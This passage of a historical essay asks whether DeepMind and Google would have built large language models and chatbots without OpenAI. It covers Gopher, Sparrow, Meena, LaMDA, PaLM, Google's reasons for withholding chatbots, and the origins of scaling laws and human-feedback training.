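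In 2020 Irving and Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. It had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind finished training it that December but did not announce it for another year. As Fortune reported on 8 December 2021, Gopher was clearly more accurate than earlier models on many tasks, especially questions about specialist subjects. It improved little on them in logic and mathematics.

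Even then, Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Gopher, told Fortune that DeepMind's researchers did not think language or scale was "the only way to go". He described such work as one part of a broader portfolio. Fortune noted that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu or its own sister teams at Google.

Gopher is not an independent result, so it is weak evidence that DeepMind would have built large language models without OpenAI. DeepMind's researchers had read about GPT-2 before they began, they could read about GPT-3 during the year they built Gopher, and Irving, one of the project's two founders, had come from OpenAI. Wiener's remark about the atomic bomb applies here, because Irving kept OpenAI's secrets, but his confidence was enough to show DeepMind that the problem could be solved.

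DeepMind might have managed without him. Rae already knew how to train language models, Google had the chips, and the team built a model larger than GPT-3 in less than a year. But DeepMind had not been convinced that such a model was worth building. Someone else might have convinced it, most obviously Google Brain, which was training its own large language models. It is hard to say when DeepMind's leaders would have listened, though, since Leike's talk had not persuaded them.

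Mallaby's account also deserves some caution, although he had better access than any other historian has had. The Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* describes more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, along with interviews with rivals and with Suleyman, his estranged co-founder. But a story in which one newcomer spurs a slow company into action is attractive to a biographer, and it also fits Ngo's argument that safety researchers did much to speed up AI. The timing supports them both, since the work began only after Irving arrived. But GPT-3 appeared in the same year and might have been enough to prompt the work.

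### Sparrow, the chatbot that stayed in the laboratory

While others took over the work of making models larger, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. It was built on a successor to Gopher and trained with RLHF, as ChatGPT would be. DeepMind added 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Volunteers tried to trick Sparrow into breaking them, and DeepMind used these attempts to train another network to recognise violations. Sparrow could also search Google and show the evidence for its answers. It gave a plausible, supported answer to 78% of factual questions, and people trying to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

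Hassabis had not expected adding reinforcement learning to a language model to work either. Ngo quotes him as saying that it "seemed too easy", but the team went ahead and it worked. He later agreed that nobody could have built a real chatbot without human feedback.

Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind and other laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems" at the time of ChatGPT. Sparrow is the obvious candidate for DeepMind's. Its method was similar to ChatGPT's, but nobody can know whether people would have liked it as much, because DeepMind never released it. Irving brought his experience of OpenAI's work on human feedback to this project too, so Sparrow is no more independent of OpenAI than Gopher is.

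Hassabis has given two explanations for why such systems stayed private. One is that they made things up, which is a reason for caution. The other, which he gave in both the Guardian interview and the one with Abram, is that researchers were so close to the technology that they noticed its flaws and failed to see how useful people would find it. That second reason is a misjudgment of demand, and it no longer applies once people want the product. By January 2023 DeepMind was considering a limited private test of Sparrow.

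### The safety board and the bid for independence

DeepMind's founders did take one early step that is hard to explain except by concern about the technology. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, they made it a condition that Google set up an ethics board, and they insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. This cannot have been a response to OpenAI, which was founded nearly two years later. *The Economist*'s sister magazine, *1843*, reported in 2019 that the founders and Google had signed an agreement giving the board ultimate control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

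The board achieved little. It met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and its guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both men heard DeepMind's plans and were backing OpenAI before the end of the year. Hassabis was furious and felt they had used what they heard against him. Google never published the board members' names.

The founders then tried to loosen Google's control by other means. Suleyman pressed hardest for outside oversight. The founders thought no single company should control technology as powerful as AGI, so they spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was to use a structure that nonprofits use. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks in April, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

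Sutskever and Brockman had expressed much the same fear of concentrated control in their 2017 letter to Musk, though they feared that Hassabis would hold it. Meanwhile, Hassabis and his co-founders were asking Google to limit its power over DeepMind, and perhaps over whatever DeepMind built. OpenAI and DeepMind were closer on this question than the founders' emails suggest.

The failure of DeepMind's safety board is a poor guide to what would have happened without OpenAI, because OpenAI's founding was one of the things that damaged the board. If Musk and Hoffman had stayed on good terms with Hassabis, the board might have met again and gained some authority. But it might have failed anyway. In 2021 Google had the legal power to refuse to give up control of a technology it had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for, and there is no sign that a friendlier relationship with Musk would have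 made it agree.

### Caution and a mistaken bet

DeepMind was slow with language models before 2020 mainly because it made a research bet that turned out badly. A bad bet delays a company only until it sees the mistake, whereas caution can keep delaying it. Suppose that, without OpenAI, DeepMind had begun its first large language model in 2023 instead of 2020. If it had only misjudged the technology, it would then have worked at full speed, and it might soon have made up part of the three years because chips would have been cheaper and it could perhaps have copied some results from Google Brain. If it had also been cautious, and had spent an extra six months studying each model before training the next, it would have lost another three years over the following six models, and more after that.

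Some of DeepMind's behaviour does look like lasting caution. It waited a year to announce Gopher, and published a study alongside it of 21 possible harms from language models, including misinformation and environmental damage. It had no plans to sell the model. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, its head of research, told Fortune only that commercial use was "not the focus right now", which could equally mean that DeepMind was busy with other things.

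Concern about safety did not always slow DeepMind down. Legg, who worried about AGI more than almost anyone there, founded a team to build it, and Irving started Gopher because he wanted to make AI safe. One argument at DeepMind, as Ngo recalls it, was that safety researchers needed strong language models to study. Another was that language models were a safer road to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it was good to speed them up. Ngo now thinks people mostly used these arguments to justify what they already wanted to do, and he points out that DeepMind soon applied reinforcement learning to its language models. The people who took AGI most seriously were often the most eager to work on it, and DeepMind would have employed such people even if OpenAI had not existed.

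Even so, the mistaken bet could have lasted for some years. DeepMind's senior scientists had held their view of language since 2010, and their successes with games seemed to confirm it. If no other company had built a GPT-3, they might have continued with simulated worlds until someone at Google Brain or elsewhere proved them wrong. This supports the view that OpenAI made large language models arrive sooner, but only if the rest of the field would also have been slow, which DeepMind's conduct cannot establish.

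The race may also have slowed research in some ways. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure now stops companies from sharing some of their results, and that they have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers. Albergotti suggests that the commercial success of today's AI might delay whatever comes after it. Without the race, laboratories would have had fewer chips, but they might have published more and spent a larger share of their computation on research. This probably wouldn't have made up for the lost funding, and Hassabis told Abram that the race has sped up progress.

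### Would Hassabis have kept to his plan?

Hassabis gave his fullest account of the slow plan more than three years after ChatGPT, so he may have improved it in hindsight. But parts of it clearly predate ChatGPT. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025), who conducted that interview, recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. The ethics board dates from 2014. Hassabis had also sometimes talked about gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to build AGI safely.

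CERN belongs to its member countries and publishes its results, whereas the secluded team in that older idea would have worked for Google and answered to it. Both plans involve careful scientists and no race. But the secluded version also leaves Hassabis in charge, and it is close to what OpenAI's founders feared. As the plan became less likely to happen, Hassabis may have come to remember it as more international than it was.

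Hassabis also had an interest in everyone else going slowly. While DeepMind was ahead, it lost nothing if its rivals agreed to wait, and once OpenAI had overtaken it, he had reason to call OpenAI reckless. Mallaby, who admires him, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026). A few months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime", and he sped up rather than let OpenAI win. Without OpenAI, he might never have felt at war, but a strong challenge from Facebook or a Chinese company could have had the same effect on him.

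Google could also have overruled Hassabis. DeepMind depended on Google for money and computers, and after the 2021 decision it had no legal way to refuse an instruction. For years this hardly mattered, because Google let the laboratory work without contributing to its profits and was rich enough to have continued doing so for a long time. Even in 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money from AI through advertising. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was already testing advertisements.

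But Google tolerated DeepMind's patience when nobody knew how to make much money from general AI. Once a chatbot or a programming assistant looked profitable, Google's executives would have had good reason to ask for one, with or without OpenAI. They might have been slow to ask because a chatbot could threaten the search business, but Hassabis would not have made the decision alone. The promises of 2014 offered little protection against such a request. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons, citing global competition, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who signed the announcement.

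## What Google built and withheld, from the transformer to PaLM

DeepMind's doubts about language would have mattered less if Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, had pursued language models on its own. Brain researchers helped invent the transformer, and by 2022 Google had trained several language models with more parameters than GPT-3. These models are the best evidence that AI would have advanced as far without OpenAI. But most of them came after OpenAI's first GPT, and their developers had read OpenAI's papers.

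The last column of the table is a judgement, based on dates and on the work that each team cited.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Type | Purpose | Independent of OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | January 2017 | up to 137 billion | Sparse | Predicting text, translation | Yes |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 213 million | Dense | Translation | Yes |
| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | Dense | Understanding text | No, built on GPT-1's approach |
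| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Dense | Many language tasks in one format | Partly |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | Conversation | Mostly |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | Sparse | Translation into English | Mostly |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | Filling gaps in text | Partly |
| LaMDA | May 2021, paper January 2022 | 137 billion | Dense | Conversation | Partly |
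| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | Sparse | General | No, modelled on GPT-3 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | Dense | General | No, modelled on GPT-3 |

### Google before GPT-1

In January 2017, seventeen months before GPT-1, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that their goal was "to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", and they thought more hardware should be enough to reach it. The team included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jeff Dean, who later ran Google's AI research. So there are some important exceptions to Branwen's claim that people at Google mostly did not believe in scaling.

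Their method, called a mixture of experts, produces sparse models. Shazeer and colleagues added a layer containing up to 131,072 small networks, called experts, and a gating network that gives each expert a weight for the word at hand. For an input x, the layer's output is

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. The gating network sets almost all the weights to zero, and the computer skips those experts. Extra experts therefore add parameters but hardly any computation.

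The team trained models like this on 100 billion words of news. The best had 68 billion parameters in its expert layer. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 39% lower than that of an ordinary network using the same amount of computation. A version with 137 billion parameters in that layer did worse, possibly because it was too sparse. The design extends a paper that Sutskever co-wrote in 2013, but that was two years before OpenAI existed, so the result is still independent of OpenAI.

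The transformer followed five months later, and Shazeer worked on that too. Its larger version beat the previous record for English-to-German translation by more than two points, scoring 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. When Vaswani and colleagues tried networks of different sizes, they found that "as expected, bigger models are better".

Google also had early versions of the other parts of GPT-1. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained a language model at Google and then trained it for particular tasks. In January 2018, a Google team that again included Shazeer trained a transformer to write Wikipedia-style articles one token at a time. GPT-1 used the same variant of the transformer, and OpenAI was the first to combine it with pretraining like Dai and Le's.

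### BERT and T5

Google followed GPT-1 four months later with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which kept the two stages but changed the first. GPT-1 learns to predict each token from the ones before it, while BERT learns to fill in a randomly hidden 15% of tokens using the words on both sides. This helps with tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, but makes BERT poorly suited to writing.

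Devlin and colleagues made the smaller of their two BERT models the same size as GPT-1 for comparison. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-1 averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. The team was trying to outperform GPT-1, so BERT is not an independent result. But the team also drew on ELMo, a pretrained network from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and on Dai and Le's work. Something like BERT would probably have appeared without GPT-1, perhaps a little later.

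BERT's success may have led Google away from models that write. T5, a year later, also learned by filling gaps. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) gave every task the same form, with text as both input and output. To get a translation, for example, a user would put "translate English to German:" before the sentence. The largest T5 model had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 and set records on many tests.

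Raffel and colleagues described T5 as a survey of existing methods, and they cited work from Baidu and Google alongside GPT-2 when discussing the benefits of size. Google would have had reason to build a model of T5's size without GPT-2, since by 2019 it already had a dense translation model with 6 billion parameters. But T5 was still trained further on the tasks it was tested on, and it lacked GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

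### Meena's conversation test

In 2015, a few months before OpenAI was founded, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network to hold simple conversations. Le later worked on Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Meena by paying people to chat with it about anything they liked. They collected 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns each. The raters judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was also specific to that context. If somebody says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit almost any remark. A reply about Roger Federer makes sense and is specific. The score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

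The second judgement stops a dull program from scoring well. The researchers wrote one that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, 70% of its replies made sense but none were specific, so it scored 35%.

Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for Mitsuku, the best of the other chatbots. People fell short of 100% mainly because they were often vague; 97% of their remarks made sense, but only 75% were specific. Without a filter and careful tuning of how it chose its replies, Meena scored 72%.

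Meena's near-human score makes Google look closer to ChatGPT than it was. The raters used common sense to judge whether a reply was reasonable, so they would not have caught every false statement. They were also rating small talk, which is easier than drafting a letter or correcting a program. In one conversation Meena made a good joke about a cow that had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", adding that horses go to "Hayvard", but this is little evidence of whether it could have helped anyone with their work.

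More importantly, Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a chatbot could reach high quality just by being made larger, without hand-designed parts. Across many versions of Meena, those with lower perplexity had higher conversation scores, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation. They published this in the same month as OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. They compared Meena's size with GPT-2's, but they had no OpenAI chatbot to copy, so Google had its own reason to build a much larger conversational model.

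Meena also shows how much computation Google was willing to spend. Researchers often estimate the cost of training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens the model reads, and then by six. Meena read about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so this gives

6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. By this rough estimate, Google had used half as much computation to train a chatbot before OpenAI announced GPT-3. But the chatbot was a fairly small model, trained on the same conversations 164 times.

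### GShard and the trouble with counting parameters

A month after GPT-3, Google announced a model with more than three times as many parameters. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combined the transformer with the 2017 mixture of experts to translate 100 languages into English. The best model had 600 billion parameters, far too many for one chip, so the GShard software spread them across 2,048 processor cores.

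In GShard, every core keeps a full copy of the attention layers, which compare words with each other, and applies it to a different share of the text. The expert layers are too big to copy, so each core holds one of the 2,048 experts in each layer. When a token reaches an expert layer, the gating network picks at most two experts for it. The token's data goes to the cores that hold those experts, and the results are sent back and combined. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, and a token skips the layer if both of its experts are full.

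Gating networks tend to select the same few experts, so the training program penalizes uneven use. The engineers only have to mark a few large tables of numbers to be copied or split, and the software works out the rest. With 16 times as many experts and cores, each training step took only 1.7 times as long.

The 600-billion-parameter model finished training in four days and had an average BLEU score of 44.3, compared with 30.8 for separate models that each handled one language. Google's best dense model for the same job had 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks to train on the same number of cores, and scored 36.9. The team also tried a trillion-parameter model but left out its results because numerical problems made it hard to train.

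Even so, GShard's model was much smaller than GPT-3 when measured by the number of parameters used on each token. *GLaM*, a later Google paper by Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), lists about 1.5 billion for GShard's model and 175 billion, all of its parameters, for GPT-3. Lepikhin and colleagues themselves warned against judging large models by their total parameter counts. GShard's model could also do only one task, whereas GPT-3 could do many.

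*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) is an even clearer example. It reached the trillion-parameter goal set in 2017, with a model that sends each token to a single expert. The model had over 140 times as many parameters as the largest T5 but did about a seventh as much computation on each piece of text, and it reached the same accuracy at predicting missing words four times faster. A second version, with 395 billion parameters, scored 87.5 on a harder successor to GLUE, slightly below T5's 89.3, though it had trained on about half as much text.

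GShard mostly continued Google's own work on translation, and a project of that size must have begun before GPT-3 appeared. The paper cites GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws, but neither changed the project. OpenAI had more influence on Switch Transformer, in which Fedus and colleagues wrote that they were "heeding" OpenAI's scaling results when they looked for a way to add parameters with less computation.

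### Google's models after GPT-3

With GLaM, Google adopted the goals OpenAI had set with GPT-3, as well as its emphasis on size. Like GPT-3, GLaM continues text and learns tasks from examples in its prompt. Du and colleagues tested it on 29 of the tasks OpenAI had used. Given a few examples, GLaM averaged 68.1, compared with 65.2 for GPT-3. GLaM is sparse, using only 97 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters on each token, and training it took about a third of the energy that GPT-3 took. Google's long experience with sparse models helped it to beat GPT-3 with less energy.

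LaMDA, Meena's successor, had about 50 times as many parameters and nearly 40 times as much training text. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it for 58 days on 1,024 chips. They then collected 6,400 conversations and paid people to label the replies, and the model learned from these labels to discard unsafe replies and prefer interesting ones. It could also check its statements with a search system, a calculator and a translator. Making the model larger brought its conversation closer to human quality, but helped much less with safety or with basing factual claims on real sources. The extra training improved both, but they remained below the human level.

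In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's scaling laws had inspired their experiments with size, and they cited GPT-3 as an example of what scaling could do. But they also cited the link between size and quality found in Meena, Google's earlier chatbot. LaMDA is the hardest of the ten to classify because Google had its own reasons for building it and OpenAI's success strengthened them.

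Google announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. According to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), PaLM learned from a few examples, as GPT-3 did, and came close to human performance on four tasks. It had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. The comparison is fair because PaLM was dense, although the survey attributes its size to a sparse design. Google trained PaLM without revenue from a public chatbot and before ChatGPT caused alarm.

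### Would Google have built such models?

Google would very probably have built large language models without OpenAI. By January 2020 it had the transformer, the chips, a goal of building a trillion-parameter model and its own evidence that larger chatbots were better. It was also willing to use about half as much computation as GPT-3 took on a single experiment.

It is less clear that Google would soon have built a large dense model that could take on new tasks from its prompt. Before GPT-3, Google's largest models were sparse and translated text, while its best general models learned to fill gaps in text and were then trained further for each task. None of this work was leading directly to such a model. Google might have kept improving its translation and search tools for some time before anyone there noticed how much a general model could do.

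Meena was Google's most likely route to a large general-purpose language model without GPT-3. Its developers wanted a better chatbot and had evidence that a bigger network would give them one. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that LaMDA could serve as a general language model before its extra training, so people testing a model like it would probably have discovered that it could translate and summarize as well as chat. Without GPT-3 as a precedent, the developers might have gone from Meena's 2.6 billion parameters to 10 or 20 billion before risking LaMDA's 137 billion. Each intermediate model would have taken months to build and test.

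This route also depended on a few enthusiasts. Shazeer worked on seven of the ten models in the table. OpenAI's belief in scaling depended on a small group too, but that group could decide what its whole laboratory did, which Shazeer could not do at Google.

### Why Google released no chatbot

Google released BERT, T5 and Switch Transformer for anyone to download, and in October 2019 it began using BERT to interpret search queries. It held back Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, which the public could have talked to directly.

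Daniel De Freitas, who started Meena and appears on its paper as Daniel Adiwardana, and Shazeer both wanted to release it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2023, describes them pressing for a launch more than two years earlier. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* says they wanted to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to Google Assistant. Managers stalled, and both men left. The LaMDA paper of January 2022 already lists their contributions as work done while at Google.

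Shazeer later said that a large company worries about launching something that can say anything, and weighs that risk against what it might gain. In his account, Google did not expect a chatbot to become popular enough to justify the risk to its reputation. Such a launch had already gone badly for Microsoft, which put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day after it copied other users' abuse. Fortune (2023) suggests that the failure may have helped Microsoft in the long run.

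Google's executives said they withheld Meena because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on the Journal's reporting. The article adds that they were sensitive to criticism because Google had recently fired two prominent AI ethics researchers. If so, the safety objection was partly about reputation.

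Accuracy is the best documented of the reasons for withholding the models, because the evidence dates from before ChatGPT. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that models like LaMDA tend to produce plausible but false statements, and in their own tests LaMDA was less reliable than people. False answers are especially awkward for Google because people use its search engine to find out what is true.

The evidence that Google withheld chatbots to protect its search revenue is mostly circumstantial. Advertisements beside search results brought in more than half of Google's income, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for them. Google's managers surely noticed this, but the developers emphasize reputation and safety in their accounts. It is hard to tell whether the threat to advertising alone would have stopped a launch.

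Everyone involved also has an interest in how the story is told. De Freitas and Shazeer left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI, so it suits them to describe Google as timid. Google's executives would rather be called careful than slow. Both sides agree that Google had a working chatbot and chose not to launch it, and the LaMDA paper supports the claim that Google had one.

### What changed after ChatGPT

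In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, issued a "code red" and directed staff towards AI that generates text and images. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that one AI team had been told in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. Google also said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releasing such products, according to Fast Company Middle East. On 6 February it announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

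Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and opened it to a limited group of users in March 2023. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, so Google had most of what it needed before ChatGPT appeared. The quick announcement suggests that executives had changed their minds about launching a chatbot, since ten weeks is too short to invent one.

The early results suggest that their fears were reasonable. In Bard's first advertisement, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But by then Google also had to consider what it might lose by waiting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he hoped his company's moves would make Google "come out and show that they can dance".

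Google became more secretive as well. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes new limits on publishing research, which Dean announced to staff at a quarterly meeting. According to one former researcher, approval for a paper on language models could require several intense reviews by senior staff. The article also reports that Google lowered its standards for launching AI products, which made some employees uneasy. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept publishing freely for longer, which would have helped its other rivals catch up.

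In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis took charge, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. Until then the two laboratories had built separate language models, Gopher at DeepMind and LaMDA and PaLM at Brain. The merger let them pool researchers and chips for a single series of models, Gemini, which Google launched that December. DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to gain more independence from Google, so the merger would have been harder to arrange without an emergency.

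### Would Google have released one?

Google was already moving slowly towards a release before ChatGPT. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered a few narrow activities, including a conversation meant to stay on the subject of dogs. Google would probably have widened access as the model became more accurate, and might eventually have put a restricted version into Assistant or search. Nothing in Google's behaviour suggests it was about to give everyone an open-ended chatbot.

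Better training could reduce false answers, but Google would still have had two reasons to wait. As a famous company, it would always have had more to lose from an offensive reply than a start-up, and its search business would have kept making money. Google overcame these objections quickly only after a rival showed that the public wanted a chatbot. Without such a rival, it could easily have waited several more years.

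A company other than OpenAI could have been that rival. De Freitas and Shazeer opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. It offered conversations with invented characters and attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, and they founded it after investors had seen from GPT-3 what language models could do. But they had wanted to launch a chatbot since their time at Google, and they had the skill to build one elsewhere. If Google had kept refusing to release one, competition from its own former employees might have forced it to.

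## Who else found scaling laws, human-feedback training and reasoning training

Besides a transformer and a large budget, the developers of a chatbot like ChatGPT needed some assurance that a bigger model would be better, and a way to make the model answer people instead of just continuing their text. Later reasoning models needed a further training method. OpenAI gets most of the credit for scaling laws, RLHF and reasoning training, but other groups had early versions of all three, and some had theirs first. How much OpenAI's absence would have mattered depends on whether those groups were independent of it and whether they would have used the methods on the same scale.

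### Scaling laws

The scaling laws of language models are power laws, which means that each time a model doubles in size, its error shrinks by the same percentage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI's version. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text to learn from, the formula is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For models the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion), this gives

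L(1.5 billion) ≈ 58,700^0.076 ≈ 2.30

L(175 billion) ≈ 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60

A model 117 times as large therefore has a predicted error 30% lower, or about 5% lower for each doubling in size. The large constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues found the curve by training and measuring many models, and had no solid theory of why it has this shape.

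Researchers had seen similar curves long before. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the programs kept improving as the amount of text grew. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published the first large study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The experiments would have taken a single graphics processor about 50 years. In all four fields the error fell along a power law as the data grew.

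For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about −0.066. Hestness and colleagues got almost exactly the same exponent from two quite different network designs. A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. They also pointed out that a company could extend the curve to estimate how much data and computation it would need for a given accuracy.

Hestness and colleagues published their paper six months before GPT-1 appeared, so it is an independent result. If anything, Baidu's work influenced OpenAI's. The paper cites Baidu's earlier Deep Speech 2 as a system whose errors fell along a power law, and Dario Amodei, who helped build Deep Speech 2, later moved to OpenAI and guided its study of scaling laws.

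A group based mainly at universities came even closer to OpenAI's result. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted one formula that covered both the size of the model and the amount of data. Leaving out a correction for very small models, they found that

error ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. They fitted the other constants to small models and used the formula to predict the errors of models with up to 16 times as many parameters and 8 times as much data. On average the predictions were within 5% of the truth. But their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

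Rosenfeld and colleagues published their paper on scaling laws in September 2019, four months before Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published theirs. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had finished their work before Rosenfeld's paper appeared, and that the two groups' predictions were similar. The two groups seem to have worked independently.

In OpenAI's paper, Kaplan and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found trends that held over a range of more than a millionfold. They showed that a transformer's shape hardly matters. For example, changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss only slightly. The paper's most useful addition was a way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Researchers had usually trained a model until it stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues found that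 they could get the same result with an estimated 65% less computation by training a larger model and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach, because a larger model learns more from each piece of text.

According to their formulas, a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model about five times as large and use only twice as much text. Suppose a laboratory has efficiently trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters and then gets a thousand times as much computation. The best model size grows by a factor of 1,000^0.73, or about 155, to about 230 billion parameters, while the amount of text grows only six or seven times. Anyone who believed the formulas therefore had a good reason to build a model like GPT-3.

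This advice was wrong in one important respect. DeepMind found in 2022 that the model and the text should grow at about the same rate, so GPT-3 and its imitators were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. But OpenAI had already used its own version of the scaling laws to justify a very large model, and the general method of extrapolating from smaller models still worked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, before the model was finished, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Such predictions make it much less risky to spend a fortune on one model.

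The same facts could also look discouraging. With Baidu's exponent, halving a language model's error would take almost 40,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues called for more computation, but they also noted how much more data language models would need and suggested that researchers look for ways to improve on the power law. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that big models might matter more than big data, and that performance would keep improving as models grew.

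Google must have had plenty of people who knew about these curves. Two of the nine Baidu authors, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, had moved there by 2019 and worked on T5. A third, Heewoo Jun, went to OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, researchers would still have known by 2019 that error falls predictably as models and data grow, and somebody would probably have added computation to the formula soon afterwards. The findings might have attracted less attention, though. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that OpenAI's paper did a lot to make academic researchers take the possibility of AGI seriously. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which made its formula easier to take seriously than one tested on 41 million parameters.

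### Learning from human judgements

Human-feedback training is older than OpenAI too. In about 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas developed a method in which a person watches a program act and presses a key to show approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these reactions and choose actions the person will like. A few years later, Riad Akrour and colleagues in France instead showed a person two ways the program could behave and asked which was better.

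In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as Akrour's. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to give every clip a score, using the rule

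probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The researchers fitted the scores to the person's choices, then used them as the reward for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did for ChatGPT. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to define a backflip.

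OpenAI and DeepMind share the credit for this paper. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. DeepMind also continued this work on its own. According to Ngo, some of the virtual characters it was training in 2019 learned partly from human feedback.

Christiano first wrote about training AI from human feedback in 2015, before OpenAI was founded, so he might well have pursued it elsewhere. But he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical because human judgements are expensive, and somebody had to show them that a few hundred could be enough.

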